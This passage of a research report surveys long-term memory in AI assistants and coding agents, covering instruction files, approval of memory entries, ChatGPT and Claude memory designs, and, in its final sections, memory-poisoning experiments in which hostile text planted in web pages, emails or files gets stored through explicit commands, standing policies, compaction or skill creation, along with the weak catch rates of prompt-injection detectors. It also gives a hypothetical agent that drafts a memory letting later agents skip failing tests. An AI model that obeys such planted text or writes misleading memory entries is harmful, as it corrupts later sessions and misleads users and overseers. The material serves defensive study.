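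In the NVIDIA games, agents that searched their memory more often per decision tended to complete more levels (a rank correlation of 0.52), which suggests that letting agents search freely may help. But there were only 25 games, the operator cut 16 of them short, and agents that were playing well may have had more worth looking up.

Fixed retrieval goes furthest, by removing the query. The software puts the same entries, or all of them, into every prompt, which reduces the number of possible sets from 8 × 10^12 to one. Including every entry is more practical than it used to be. The median store in the NVIDIA games held 129 memories, which at the overall average of 505 characters each total about 65,000 characters, a small fraction of the largest current context windows. That is still about 34 times the text that the software actually inserted per turn, and the agent would have to process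 it again on every turn.

Inserting everything also brings irrelevant memories into the conversation. *PersistBench* (2026) tested including only memories above a set similarity to the user's request. With the threshold at zero, models let memories from an unrelated area of life leak into their answers in 50% of the leakage tests, and gave sycophantic answers in 88% of the sycophancy tests. Raising the threshold to 60% cut these rates to 0% and 14%. However, in tests where a memory should have helped, the failure rate rose from 20% to 97%, because the software no longer included the memory. Having a separate model pick the memories had smaller effects. Leakage fell from 50% to 31%, sycophancy hardly changed, and failures to use a helpful memory rose from 19% to 27%.

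A developer worried mainly about later sessions doesn't need all three remedies. The model can keep writing its own queries if the ranking ignores past access and the software discards the results after the session. If the software stores transcripts, it can omit the search results, although the assistant's answers will still repeat some of the results.

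## Instruction files for coding agents: memory written or approved by people

Fixed retrieval is already standard in coding agents, which are assistants that read, edit and run a project's code. At the start of a session, the software looks for a text file of instructions and adds it to the prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a file called CLAUDE.md. Codex and many other agents read AGENTS.md, a shared format for the same purpose. A typical file contains instructions for running the tests, the project's naming conventions, and perhaps a note that some tests need a local copy of Redis, a database program.

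*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites the format's own count of more than 60,000 public code repositories with such a file. That probably makes instruction files the most widely used human-curated memory. Part of the reason is surely convenience, since the file is plain text, one copy can serve several agents, and developers already have a routine for checking changes to text files.

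### Who writes the file and who sees the change

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code advises developers to add a line to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when they find themselves retyping a correction from the last session. An organisation, a user and a project can each have a file. The software joins these files from the broadest to the most specific. None overrides another, so Claude may follow either of two conflicting rules. When the software compacts a long session into a summary, it rereads the project's main file from disk, so a rule in that file survives even if the summary leaves it out.

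When a developer adds a line after the agent makes a mistake, the line still depends on what the agent did, but a person noticed the mistake and chose the words. That person may also know why the rule exists, and *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025) recommends recording the reason next to any rule that matters. For example, a rule about the format of error messages is easier to revise if it adds that client programs read the error code and only display the message.

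Teams usually share the project's file through version control. A system such as Git stores each change as a commit, with a name, a date and the exact lines added and removed. On many teams, a colleague reviews each change before it goes in, so a new line in AGENTS.md can get the same check as a new line of code. Anyone on the team can later find out when the line was added and undo it. However, the name on the commit only shows who submitted the line, and an agent may have written it.

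Claude Code's `/init` command has Claude study the code and draft a CLAUDE.md for the developer to refine. Claude also edits the file when a user asks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which the agent can edit files in the project folder without a prior check, because people can review those edits through version control. That would include the project's instruction file, unless another setting protects it. A file that looks human-curated may then contain lines that nobody has approved, at least until somebody reads the commit.

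### The notes that agents now keep for themselves

Claude Code also has a self-editing memory, called auto memory, which is on by default in local sessions. Claude saves notes about the user's role and preferences, the user's corrections, approaches the user has confirmed, ongoing work, and where to find information. It skips facts it can work out from the code and anything CLAUDE.md already covers. At the start of each session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index file, MEMORY.md, whichever comes first. Claude opens the longer notes when it needs them.

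These notes sit in a separate folder on the user's own machine, outside the repository, so colleagues never see them, and a fact the whole team needs can easily end up there. For example, if a user types "remember that the API tests require a local Redis instance", Claude saves this to auto memory. To get it into CLAUDE.md, the user has to ask Claude to add it there or edit the file by hand.

OpenAI's *Memories* describes a similar split in Codex. A background process turns earlier conversations into memory files in a separate folder, while OpenAI advises teams to keep required guidance in AGENTS.md or other documents in the repository. The feature was off by default at launch. Users can inspect the generated files, but OpenAI advises against relying mainly on manual edits to control them.

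Separate folders help people tell the two kinds of memory apart, but the model still gets both as text in its context. Anthropic describes both as context that Claude tries to follow, with no guarantee that it will. A team could review every line of CLAUDE.md and still have an agent act on an unreviewed note. Turning auto memory off for the project prevents this.

### Do the files help? The ETH Zurich study

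Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether instruction files help agents complete tasks. They collected 138 tasks from 12 Python repositories whose developers had added such a file. Each task came from a bug fix or new feature that developers had already written. A model wrote a standard description of each task and generated tests for it, and the researchers reviewed the tests by hand. An agent succeeded if its code passed all the tests.

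Each agent attempted every task under three conditions: with no instruction file, with a file that it had generated through its recommended setup command, and with the developers' own file. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Agent and model | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
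| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

Neither kind of file made a statistically significant difference compared with no file (p = 0.21 for the developers' files and 0.37 for the model-written ones). The developers' files beat the model-written ones by about four percentage points (p = 0.038), but this is fairly weak evidence because it was the only statistically significant result among four comparisons. Much of the advantage of the developers' files over no file also comes from Qwen, the weakest model. Without Qwen, the average gain shrinks from 2.4 points to 0.5.

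The researchers also ran 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an older benchmark whose repositories had no instruction files. The success rate was about half a percentage point lower with model-written files, a difference well within what chance could produce.

The files had a clearer effect on cost. Model-written files raised it by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks, and the developers' files raised it by about 19%. With Claude Code, a task cost $1.15 with no file, $1.33 with a model-written file and $1.30 with the developers' file. The agents took account of what they read. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and searched more files. Many of the instruction files contained overviews of the repository, but these didn't help the agents find the relevant code any sooner.

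*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions another study, of Codex agents, that found efficiency improvements in running time and token use. That study didn't control for how the file's text reached the agent, so the extra cost may not apply generally.

The model-written files seem to have done so little because they normally repeat what the agent could read elsewhere in the repository, whereas a person can write down something the repository doesn't contain. When the researchers deleted all other documentation, the model-written files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out model-written files for now and limiting human-written ones to requirements the agent couldn't find otherwise.

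The study may not strictly compare human and model authors, because the researchers can't be sure who wrote the developer-committed files. Those files were shorter than the generated ones, and an AI-text detector rated them much less likely to come from a model, so people probably wrote or at least edited most of them. The study also gave each agent only one attempt per task and condition, used only Python repositories in its new benchmark, and predates stronger models.

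The experiment's larger limitation for the question of memory is that nothing accumulated across sessions. The model wrote its file from the code alone, and each task was a single session. The experiment therefore can't show whether a developer's correction stops a mistake from recurring next month, or whether an agent's own notes get worse over time. A team may also want an instruction file for reasons other than passing tests, such as making its code follow a naming convention that no test checks, and the results on uv suggest that writing the convention down would work.

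### Products that asked for approval

Writing a file by hand takes effort, so some products let the model propose an entry and ask the user to accept it. In Cursor, an AI code editor, a second model monitored the conversation and extracted memories, or the agent saved one itself, either on request or because it had identified something important. The release notes for version 1.2, *Agent Planning, Better Context & Faster Tab*, announced that users would approve memories generated in the background, "to preserve trust".

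In *Memories on start up?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user of the July 2025 version describes opening the editor and seeing a pop-up with a proposed memory. The user clicked accept and afterwards couldn't explain how it had come about.

The approval step soon ended, when Cursor removed Memories in version 2.1. A November 2025 reply in the forum thread *Are my memories gone?* explained that the removal was intentional and told users to export their entries into rules files, Cursor's equivalent of CLAUDE.md. The user who started the thread had been creating a memory every time the AI made a mistake, and found the two formats almost the same after moving the entries over.

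A reply in another thread, *Memory tool dissapeared*, contradicted this and claimed that only the screen for managing memories had gone. In December, a user reported in *Can't clear memories* that the agent still listed 32 old memories, with no way to delete them. If that is right, some users could no longer correct entries that the model was still reading.

Other companies have kept the idea. Augment Code's *Agent Memory Review* (2025) added a button that shows pending memories after a turn, so the user can approve, edit or discard each one. Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, has the strictest version, a review inbox that the *Gemini CLI release notes* date to May 2026.

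In the inbox system that Google's *Auto Memory* describes, a background agent reads past sessions that have been idle for at least three hours and contain at least ten user messages. It drafts memory updates as patches, which list the exact lines to add or remove, and the software applies a patch only after the user approves it. The background agent can't propose changes to GEMINI.md, the project's shared instruction file. But the feature is experimental and off by default, and the main agent can still edit memory files directly when the user tells it to remember something.

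### How much a reviewer stops

The best figures on approval come from a related task, approving coding agents' requests to run a command or change a file. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of these requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

A reviewer who rejects three of every hundred proposals will approve at least seven bad ones if ten are bad. If only one is bad, the reviewer could still catch it. Most commands are presumably harmless, so a 97% approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

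Anthropic also ran a more direct experiment, hiring 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, and with fatigue.

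Anthropic also used the study to promote a product, arguing that manual approval should be replaced with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer would be. Even so, the setting probably doesn't explain all of such a large gap.

Suppose a reviewer of memory entries catches each bad one with probability p, independently of the others. On average, (1 − p)/p bad entries get in before the first catch. That is about six at the testers' overall rate, five at the early rate, and nineteen at the late rate. A team that halts all writing at the first rejected entry would therefore already have several bad ones in its store. This is the policy that made the filter calculation earlier in the report look so favourable.

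People might review memories better than they review commands, because an agent proposes far fewer memories and reviewers tire less. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they read more closely when requests are rarer and more substantial, though plans may also give people more to disagree with. On the other hand, the experiment used obviously dangerous commands. A slightly wrong memory is harder to spot, and it keeps affecting sessions long after an approved command would have finished. For a reviewer who sees a few entries a week, a catch rate between the testers' 14% and the automated check's 89% seems plausible, but the evidence here doesn't narrow that wide range.

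### What approval leaves with the model

Take the tests that need Redis. An agent runs them without starting Redis, they fail, and it finishes the task without them.

A developer who writes the memory from scratch has to find out what went wrong, which takes a few minutes and some understanding of the project. The resulting entry might be "Start Redis before running the API tests." The agent influenced the entry only by making the mistake that prompted it.

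Suppose the agent drafts the entry "The API tests are unreliable and can be skipped." A developer who edits drafts might recognise the error and rewrite the line, or might only change "can be skipped" to "can be skipped for small changes". The smaller edit keeps the draft's focus on whether to run the tests, when the useful fact is how to run them. A developer who just clicks "accept" only decides not to reject the draft, which sounds reasonable because the tests did fail. The next agent then has permission to skip the tests.

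The model's wording therefore matters even when its effect is unintended, and so does the timing of its proposals. A proposal that arrives in the middle of other work is likely to get less attention than one in an inbox the developer opens on purpose, and by three weeks later the developer has forgotten the session. Omissions are also a problem. By default, Google's background agent drafts nothing unless the evidence is strong. This saves the reviewer's time, but an agent that twice falsely claimed to have run the tests might never propose a note about it.

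The ETH Zurich study gives a rough idea of the difference between the first developer and the third. In one condition, agents used a model-written file, as they would if somebody ran the setup command and accepted the result unread. They solved about four percentage points fewer tasks than they did with developer-written files. The study did not test files that a model drafted and a person edited.

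A reviewer would judge a proposed memory entry better if they also saw the part of the transcript that led to it. Anthropic's automated check for commands receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so the agent can't influence the decision with its own arguments. Memory review can't exclude all of the agent's writing, because the agent wrote the entry under review, but it can leave out the agent's reasons for wanting the entry.

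### When there are too many entries to read

The usual objection to approval is that an agent working all day may produce more notes than anyone will read, and people then look for ways to avoid reading them. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

A team could read a random sample instead. Suppose 10 of 200 entries are bad. A developer with perfect judgement who checks 20 at random has a 66% chance of drawing at least one bad entry, and finds one on average. A tired reviewer who clicks through all 200 and catches 13.6% of the bad ones would remove between one and two. The sample removes nearly as many for a tenth of the reading, and it lets the team estimate how many bad entries remain. If the estimate is high, the team can read the rest or discard the batch. Sampling is poor protection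 against a single very harmful entry, because it would miss that entry nine times out of ten.

Reviewing only high-impact entries deals better with that case, provided somebody can identify them. If the model rates the impact, it regains some of the control that review was meant to remove. Rules based on where an entry is stored or what it is about are harder for the model to influence. A note for one user's sessions could be saved without review, while a change to a file that the whole team's agents read would need approval, as would anything about tests, passwords or permissions. Topic rules will miss some entries, and a series of preferences that each look harmless could still add up to something nobody would have approved all at once.

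Version history lets an agent write notes immediately and lets people revert them later. This is reasonable for a wrong note about indentation, but less so for one that has led agents to skip the API tests for a month. Somebody has to notice the problem first, and reverting the note doesn't repair the code written in the meantime.

In Claude Code, the file people write currently has a better change history than the notes the model writes. Git usually holds a full record of changes to CLAUDE.md. For an auto memory file, Anthropic describes a timestamp of the latest write, and Claude can rewrite or delete the text. Users can move the auto memory folder, so a developer could also put it under version control, but someone would then have to read the changes.

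## ChatGPT and Claude: who writes the memory in two consumer assistants

Most people who chat with an assistant never maintain an instruction file like the ones coding agents use. ChatGPT offers custom instructions, a short text where users say what it should know about them and how it should respond. Otherwise, both ChatGPT and Claude build their memory from conversations, but their designs have moved in opposite directions. ChatGPT began with notes that the model saved during the chat and now relies on a background process. Claude relied on a background summary for most of a year before Anthropic moved most users to notes saved during the chat.

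### ChatGPT's saved notes

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and launched what it now counts as the first version that April. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or "let it pick up details itself". The chat model wrote each note through a tool called `bio`, and the software added the whole list of notes to every new conversation. Users could read the list in the settings and delete entries. From September 2024, they also saw a notice when the list changed.

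OpenAI now describes this version as relying on "strong cues", such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. Users' data suggest that ChatGPT usually saved memories without an explicit request. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 saved memories from 80 people who had used the EU's data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT histories. They searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and found an explicit request behind only 84 memories (4%). *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports nearly the same share, 4.64%, among 7,051 memory updates.

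A word search misses requests that users phrase differently, and perhaps some in other languages, since most participants lived in Europe. But it would have to miss more than nine in ten requests for users to account for half the memories.

Most of the memories were faithful to what users had told ChatGPT. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each memory with the user's full history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the low ratings were probably unfair, because the memory came from an uploaded file that GPT-4o couldn't see. Others were for memories that went slightly beyond what the user had said, such as "User likes Nirvana" for a user who wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana."

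One entry seems to record the model's own idea. A user asked ChatGPT to change somebody's occupation to something more interesting, but not travel writing, photography or anything to do with virtual reality. The saved memory lists the new occupation as creative director for a sustainable fashion brand, a job the user's message doesn't mention. This may have been what the user wanted, especially if the person was fictional, but later conversations would still start from a detail the model had supplied.

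Old memories may also influence new ones. On average, 47% of a memory's words appeared in the message that triggered it, and 63% appeared somewhere in the user's messages in that conversation. The latter figure rose to 84% when Dash and colleagues included the user's earlier memories and history. They take the rise as a possible sign of this influence, but the evidence is weak because a longer text will contain more of any sentence's words anyway.

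### From notes to dreaming

Saved notes tend to go out of date. In *Lessons from Studying Every Memory System* (2026), the developer Shlok Khemani describes a note that he was going to Bengaluru, which ChatGPT still added to his conversations when he was giving a talk in San Francisco. Khemani spent a year working out from the outside how several assistants handle memory, so his account of their internals is unofficial and based on observation.

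In April 2025 OpenAI added the first version of dreaming, which ran alongside the saved notes. Khemani found that every few days it updated a profile of almost 4,000 tokens in 16 sections, which the software added to each new conversation. The settings didn't display this profile, but Khemani got ChatGPT to print his with a prompt similar to one the programmer Simon Willison had published in May 2025.

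Khemani's profile recorded trips to both Thailand and Turkey, on overlapping dates in 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about both countries while choosing between them, but he has never been to Turkey. He and his partner chose Thailand while talking in person, so the decision never appeared in his chats. Connecting his email, which contained the bookings, to ChatGPT didn't correct the profile. Dreaming can remove a trip that is over, but in this case it also recorded the Turkey trip, which he had only considered, as real.

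OpenAI launched a new version of ChatGPT's memory in June 2026, which it considers good enough to work without the saved notes. It says it made the change because memories went stale, some were wrong, and the system had to serve hundreds of millions of users over several years. OpenAI also cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth of what it had been. A new settings page shows a summary of the memory and lets users correct it or add instructions about what ChatGPT should bring up. Where the option is available, users can switch back to the list of saved notes, which OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* now calls "legacy saved memories".

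### Claude's route in the other direction

Claude's first memory feature, released in August 2025, stored no notes. Willison's *Claude Memory* lists its two tools, one to search past conversations and another to fetch recent ones by date. Every chat started blank, and Claude used these tools when it needed something from an earlier chat. Each search appeared on screen, so users could tell when Claude was drawing on an old conversation. Chat search is still available on paid plans.

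In September 2025 Anthropic added a memory summary to Claude, starting with business customers. *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a background process that updates the summary every 24 hours from all chats outside projects, and a separate memory for each project. Khemani found that the summary was written in full sentences and was roughly 1,000 tokens long. Users could read and edit it, and their edits applied from the next conversation.

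By Khemani's figures, ChatGPT used a longer profile than Claude and updated it less often, so the two companies were using computing power differently. A longer profile takes more computing power in every conversation, because the model has to process it. More frequent updates take more whether or not the user opens a new chat.

Only Enterprise customers still have the daily summary. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced that Claude now "adds topics to memory as you chat". Each topic is a short file that the user can read, edit or delete. Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions* reports that the topic view reached users over the preceding weeks.

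The main benefit Anthropic gives is speed. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, the next conversation already has the new date. Anthropic also says that a correction to one file carries over to every later conversation. Claude Cowork, an agent that carries out longer tasks, now uses the same memory when it runs in the cloud. Anthropic writes that Claude saves topics "on its own", which suggests a self-editing memory, though the wording could also describe a second process that runs during the chat.

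The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* points out that the old design had a pause at the end of a conversation, when a user might decide that the exchange wasn't worth keeping. Faster saving leaves less time for that decision. The pause could also help with the assistant's mistakes. If Claude misunderstands something and the user corrects it ten minutes later, a process that reads the finished conversation gets the mistake and the correction together. A model that saves during the conversation may already have stored the mistake, and then has to change the entry.

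Anthropic's main published limits on this memory concern what Claude can save. By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics. If a user turns these topics on, a notice appears each time Claude saves one. Claude doesn't save them on phones where the app is too old to show the notice. Claude won't save some information, such as government ID numbers and criminal history, even if the user asks.

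### Five versions compared

| Version | Who writes | What the writer works from | When an entry takes effect | What the user can see and change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's saved notes (2024) | The chat model | The current conversation and earlier notes | The next conversation | The full list, with deletion |
| ChatGPT's first dreaming (2025) | A background process | Past conversations | After an update, every few days | An off switch and requests in chat, but no view of the profile |
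| ChatGPT's memory summary (2026) | A background process | Past conversations and, for some users, files and connected apps | After an update, which OpenAI calls continual | An overview, with corrections |
| Claude's daily summary (2025) | A background process | Past chats | Within 24 hours, or the next conversation for a user's edits | The whole summary, with editing |
| Claude's topics (2026) | Claude, during the chat | The current chat | The next conversation | Every topic file, with editing and deletion |

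The assistant still has some part in writing the memory in all of the background versions. A user can ask it during a chat to change what it remembers, and how it interprets the request can affect the entry.

OpenAI moved memory writing to a background process because the old notes went out of date, and Anthropic moved it into the chat because the old summary was slow. Neither company presents its change as a way to limit the model's influence over its own memory, so the changes don't show whether either company considers self-editing memory safe.

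ChatGPT users can also make memory read-only for one conversation. Before starting a temporary chat, they choose whether it can use existing memories. Either way, it doesn't create or update any. The user can therefore get a personalized answer while keeping an odd or private conversation out of memory. This protection ends if the user saves the chat, because ChatGPT then treats it as a regular one. Similarly, ChatGPT's locked chats can use regular memory, but new messages in them don't personalize regular chats.

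### What OpenAI's scores measure

OpenAI tested its three generations of memory internally. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* gives the results for 2025 and 2026:

| OpenAI's internal test | 2025: saved notes plus first dreaming | 2026: new dreaming |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy over time | 52.2% | 75.1% |

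The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* adds that the saved notes of 2024 scored 41.5% on recall and 31.4% on preferences.

In the recall test, the model gets a request that depends on something the user said earlier. OpenAI's example is a question about which flash equipment to buy for "my photography setup", where a good answer takes the user's camera into account. The preference test checks, for example, whether a vegetarian gets vegetarian suggestions. The third test covers requests where the right answer has changed over time, such as a takeaway order from someone who has returned from Singapore.

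Failures on recall and on accuracy over time fell by almost half, and failures to follow preferences fell by about a third. The new system still gets a quarter of the time-dependent requests wrong.

The scores don't show whether the new memory is safer. All three tests score the model on using true and relevant information, so they don't count false entries in a user's memory. Khemani's profile could have supplied a perfect answer about his trip to Thailand while still listing the one to Turkey. A system that remembers more will tend to do better on recall, even if it also stores things it shouldn't. The tests also don't measure whether a hostile web page or a misled assistant can add something to memory, or whether ChatGPT brings up a memory where it doesn't belong.

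The results also don't show who should write the memory. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI changed the writer, but it also let the writer draw on many conversations at once and revise old entries as time passed. A chat model given the same chance to reread and revise might have improved just as much. The results do suggest that a memory needs regular revision to stay current, which is a problem for any design that forbids changes to old entries and relies on the newest entry to override them.

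### What the user can check

Users can correct a memory only if they can find the error. With the saved notes of 2024, they could read every entry the model received, but the summary page of 2026 shows less. OpenAI states that the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for it, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. Khemani describes the page as a model's summary of a hidden profile, which is itself a model's summary of the conversations.

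ChatGPT may also list sources below a reply, such as a past chat or a file, but OpenAI warns that these "may not show every factor that shaped a response". A user who finds nothing wrong in the summary or the sources therefore can't conclude that the memory is free of errors. The "Don't mention this again" control only reduces how often ChatGPT refers to something, and leaves the original source in place.

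In the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, Deltarune objected that an automatic summary can't preserve exact details, exceptions and priorities. Another user had stored rules for handling drafts and uncertainty as saved memories, because custom instructions had too little room. A third worried that the summary would reduce detailed notes about stock, prices and clients to the fact that the user works in jewellery. Someone signing as Mark G. replied that the summary was not meant to replace saved memories, and passed the complaints on for review.

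These users valued the list because they wrote parts of it on purpose. In Dash and colleagues' data, explicit requests accounted for only 4% of memories, but 25 of the 65 participants with any saved memories had made at least one such request, so their lists were partly human-curated. OpenAI could keep that part by letting users pin exact entries that the background process must leave alone, as one person in the thread suggested.

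Claude's users can check more than ChatGPT's can. Anthropic states that everything Claude remembers appears in the list of topics, and Claude's replies link to the old chats they refer to. Users who look can therefore find errors more easily. But a wrong topic can affect a conversation the user starts a minute later, whereas in the background versions a wrong entry has no effect until the next update.

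### Whether the writer reads the assistant's replies

A background process can read the whole conversation or only what the user typed. If it reads only the user's messages, the update, in the notation used earlier, changes from U(M(t), o(t), u(t)) to U(M(t), u(t)), and the assistant's output o(t) cannot enter memory directly.

When a model gets stuck on a bug, Willison starts a fresh chat to get rid of the bad context, and he had worried that ChatGPT's memory would carry it over. In September 2025 he reported a finding by Khemani that reassured him. ChatGPT was adding a list of recent conversations to each new chat, but the list contained only the user's messages.

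That finding covers only what the new chat received. The profile was a separate part of the model's input, and the process that wrote it may have read both sides of the conversation. One section of Willison's profile, "Assistant Response Preferences", described how he liked ChatGPT to answer. Such a section would be easier to write with ChatGPT's answers at hand, although the user's reactions might have been enough.

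The exclusion may no longer hold. OpenAI says the current process works from "chat history" and lists "past chats" among its sources, without limiting either to the user's messages. Khemani adds that ChatGPT gained a tool that searches old conversations and returns summarized context. When notes are saved during the chat, as in ChatGPT's original list and probably Claude's topics, the model writing them already has its own replies in context.

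Leaving out the assistant's replies would block some of the errors described above. The detail about the creative director could have entered memory only if the user had repeated it. An instruction that the assistant wrote in a reply, or copied there from a web page, would reach the memory writer only if the user pasted it back into the chat.

Reading only the user's messages would also prevent one way that old errors get reinforced. Suppose Khemani's profile lists a trip to Turkey that he never took. ChatGPT mentions the trip in five conversations about restaurants, and he ignores the remark each time. A process that reads whole transcripts may treat those five mentions as confirmation. One that reads only his messages wouldn't see them, but would still get the correction if he wrote "I've never been to Turkey".

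The drawback is that people often answer in fragments. If the assistant offers two hotels and the user types "the second one", the writer can't tell which hotel the user means because it doesn't see the assistant's message, so it can only drop the preference or guess. The same limitation helps when the assistant asks whether to keep everything vegetarian from now on and the user replies "sure", since the writer can't see the question and has nothing to record.

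A possible compromise is to let the writer read the assistant's replies to interpret the user's words, then check that those words support each entry. Dash and colleagues effectively ran this check on memories that had already been saved, using GPT-4o to rate them. Two of the researchers rated a sample of 50 memories, and GPT-4o agreed with them 93.7% of the time. Running the check before saving, and rejecting everything rated weakly supported or unsupported, would have blocked about 9% of the memories in their data. Some of those were correct and came from uploaded files, so the check would need access to the files too. It would still pass entries based on statements that the assistant had led the user to make.

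Leaving out the replies would not have prevented Khemani's original error either, because he had asked about Turkey himself. He thinks ChatGPT should have noticed the overlapping dates and asked him which trip he took. That seems sensible, and the answer "Thailand, we never went to Turkey" would be a reliable entry. But an assistant's questions also determine what there is to remember. An assistant might ask, "Which is harder for you, sticking to a budget or saying no to friends?" and the user might reply, "Saying no to friends, I guess." A memory writer that reads only the user's messages could fairly record that the user finds it hard to say no to friends, even though the assistant chose the subject and both options. The summary may also omit the "I guess".

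Dash and colleagues found that 52% of the memories contained psychological information, most often about what the user wanted. People often talk about their wishes and worries because somebody asked. Once recorded in the profile, this information influences what the assistant asks next, so the loop continues through the user's answers even if the assistant's replies are left out of the memory.

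## Tests of untrusted text reaching long-term memory

Memory poisoning means getting false or harmful content stored in an assistant's memory, for example with a prompt injection on a web page. The attacker never needs access to the memory store, because the assistant or its summarizer writes to it.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how often untrusted text reaches the long-term memory of two agents in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*. (This Dash works at Huawei and is not the one who studied ChatGPT's saved memories.) In their tests, the attacker can only plant text where the agent will come across it.

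### Four write channels

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare two hotels, and one hotel's web page contains hostile text. That text could reach memory through four channels:

- An explicit instruction tells the agent to save something. Normally the user gives it, but the model receives the user's request and the web page as one sequence of text, so it may obey a similar instruction on the page.
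- A standing policy in the system prompt, the developer's fixed instructions to the model, tells it to save whatever seems relevant or important. The model then decides whether a claim on the page qualifies.
- Compaction, the summarizing described earlier, can also write to long-term memory when the context fills up or the session ends. A long enough page can trigger it.
- After finishing a task, some agents turn what they did into a reusable procedure, or skill. If one of the steps came from the hostile page, the agent may repeat it whenever it uses the skill.

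Only the first is a direct write, in which the instruction determines what the agent stores. In the other three, a model infers what is worth keeping, so hostile text can be stored without containing any command, as long as it looks useful.

### What OpenClaw and HERMES stored

The two agents were OpenClaw and HERMES, an agent from Nous Research that writes and revises its own skills. Both ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, with their default prompts and memory settings, so the differences between them come from the surrounding software.

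Each of the 3,240 test cases contained one hostile text, hidden in the material for an ordinary task such as reading an email or running a script. After the session, another model checked whether the agent's memory contained the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. If so, the researchers opened a new session with a related request and checked whether the agent's behaviour reflected the entry.

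| Channel and type of hostile text | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used later, if stored | HERMES: stored | HERMES: used later, if stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction: open command | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Instruction: command that waits for the user to agree to something | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Standing policy: false fact | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| Standing policy: false record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
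| Compaction: repeated claim | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| Skill creation: harmful step | Not available | Not available | 58% | 62% |

Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) caution in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a conditional rate, such as how often stored text is later used, is not the success rate of a whole attack. The whole attack's success rate is the rate of storage multiplied by the rate of later use once stored. For compaction, it is about 5% on OpenClaw and 60% on HERMES.

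HERMES has a looser policy on what to save and compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also puts a snapshot of its memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it. Fixed retrieval therefore brings any poisoned entry into every session.

HERMES stored hostile text more often through compaction, its automatic summary, than through direct commands. The attack repeated its claim in several places, and the model treated the repeated claim as important. If a developer removed the agent's tool for saving notes but kept the automatic summary, hostile text could still reach memory this way.

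The study used only one model. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers pasted the hostile text into the prompt and told the agent to treat it as untrusted data. A real agent would fetch the text itself, perhaps without a warning, so the true rates could be higher.

Poisoned entries can also outlast the next session. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) found that, in attacks on Claude Code and OpenClaw, the stored instruction could still take effect after a series of harmless question-answering tasks.

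### Checking the text before or after it is stored

Dash, Ge and colleagues tested four existing prompt-injection detectors on hostile texts, and on harmless ones to see how often each raised a false alarm.

| Detector | Hostile texts caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 68% | 1% |
| CommandSans | 52% | 45% |
| PIGuard | 38% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 53% |

PromptArmor did best, but it needs a 70-billion-parameter model to read every input. Even with its low false-alarm rate, it raises about 15 false alarms for each attack it catches if one document in a thousand is hostile. Retraining or adapting the detectors for memory attacks helped only a little. PIGuard's catch rate rose to 48% and its false-alarm rate to 5%, while PromptArmor got slightly worse on both measures.

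These detectors look for commands, but many of the hostile texts contained none. PromptArmor caught 84% of the attacks with recognisable instructions and 43% of those that read like ordinary facts or records. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) found a steeper drop when it tested PromptArmor with a ChatGPT model on its own set of attacks. PromptArmor caught 85% of the versions worded as commands and 6% of the versions that described false facts or made polite requests.

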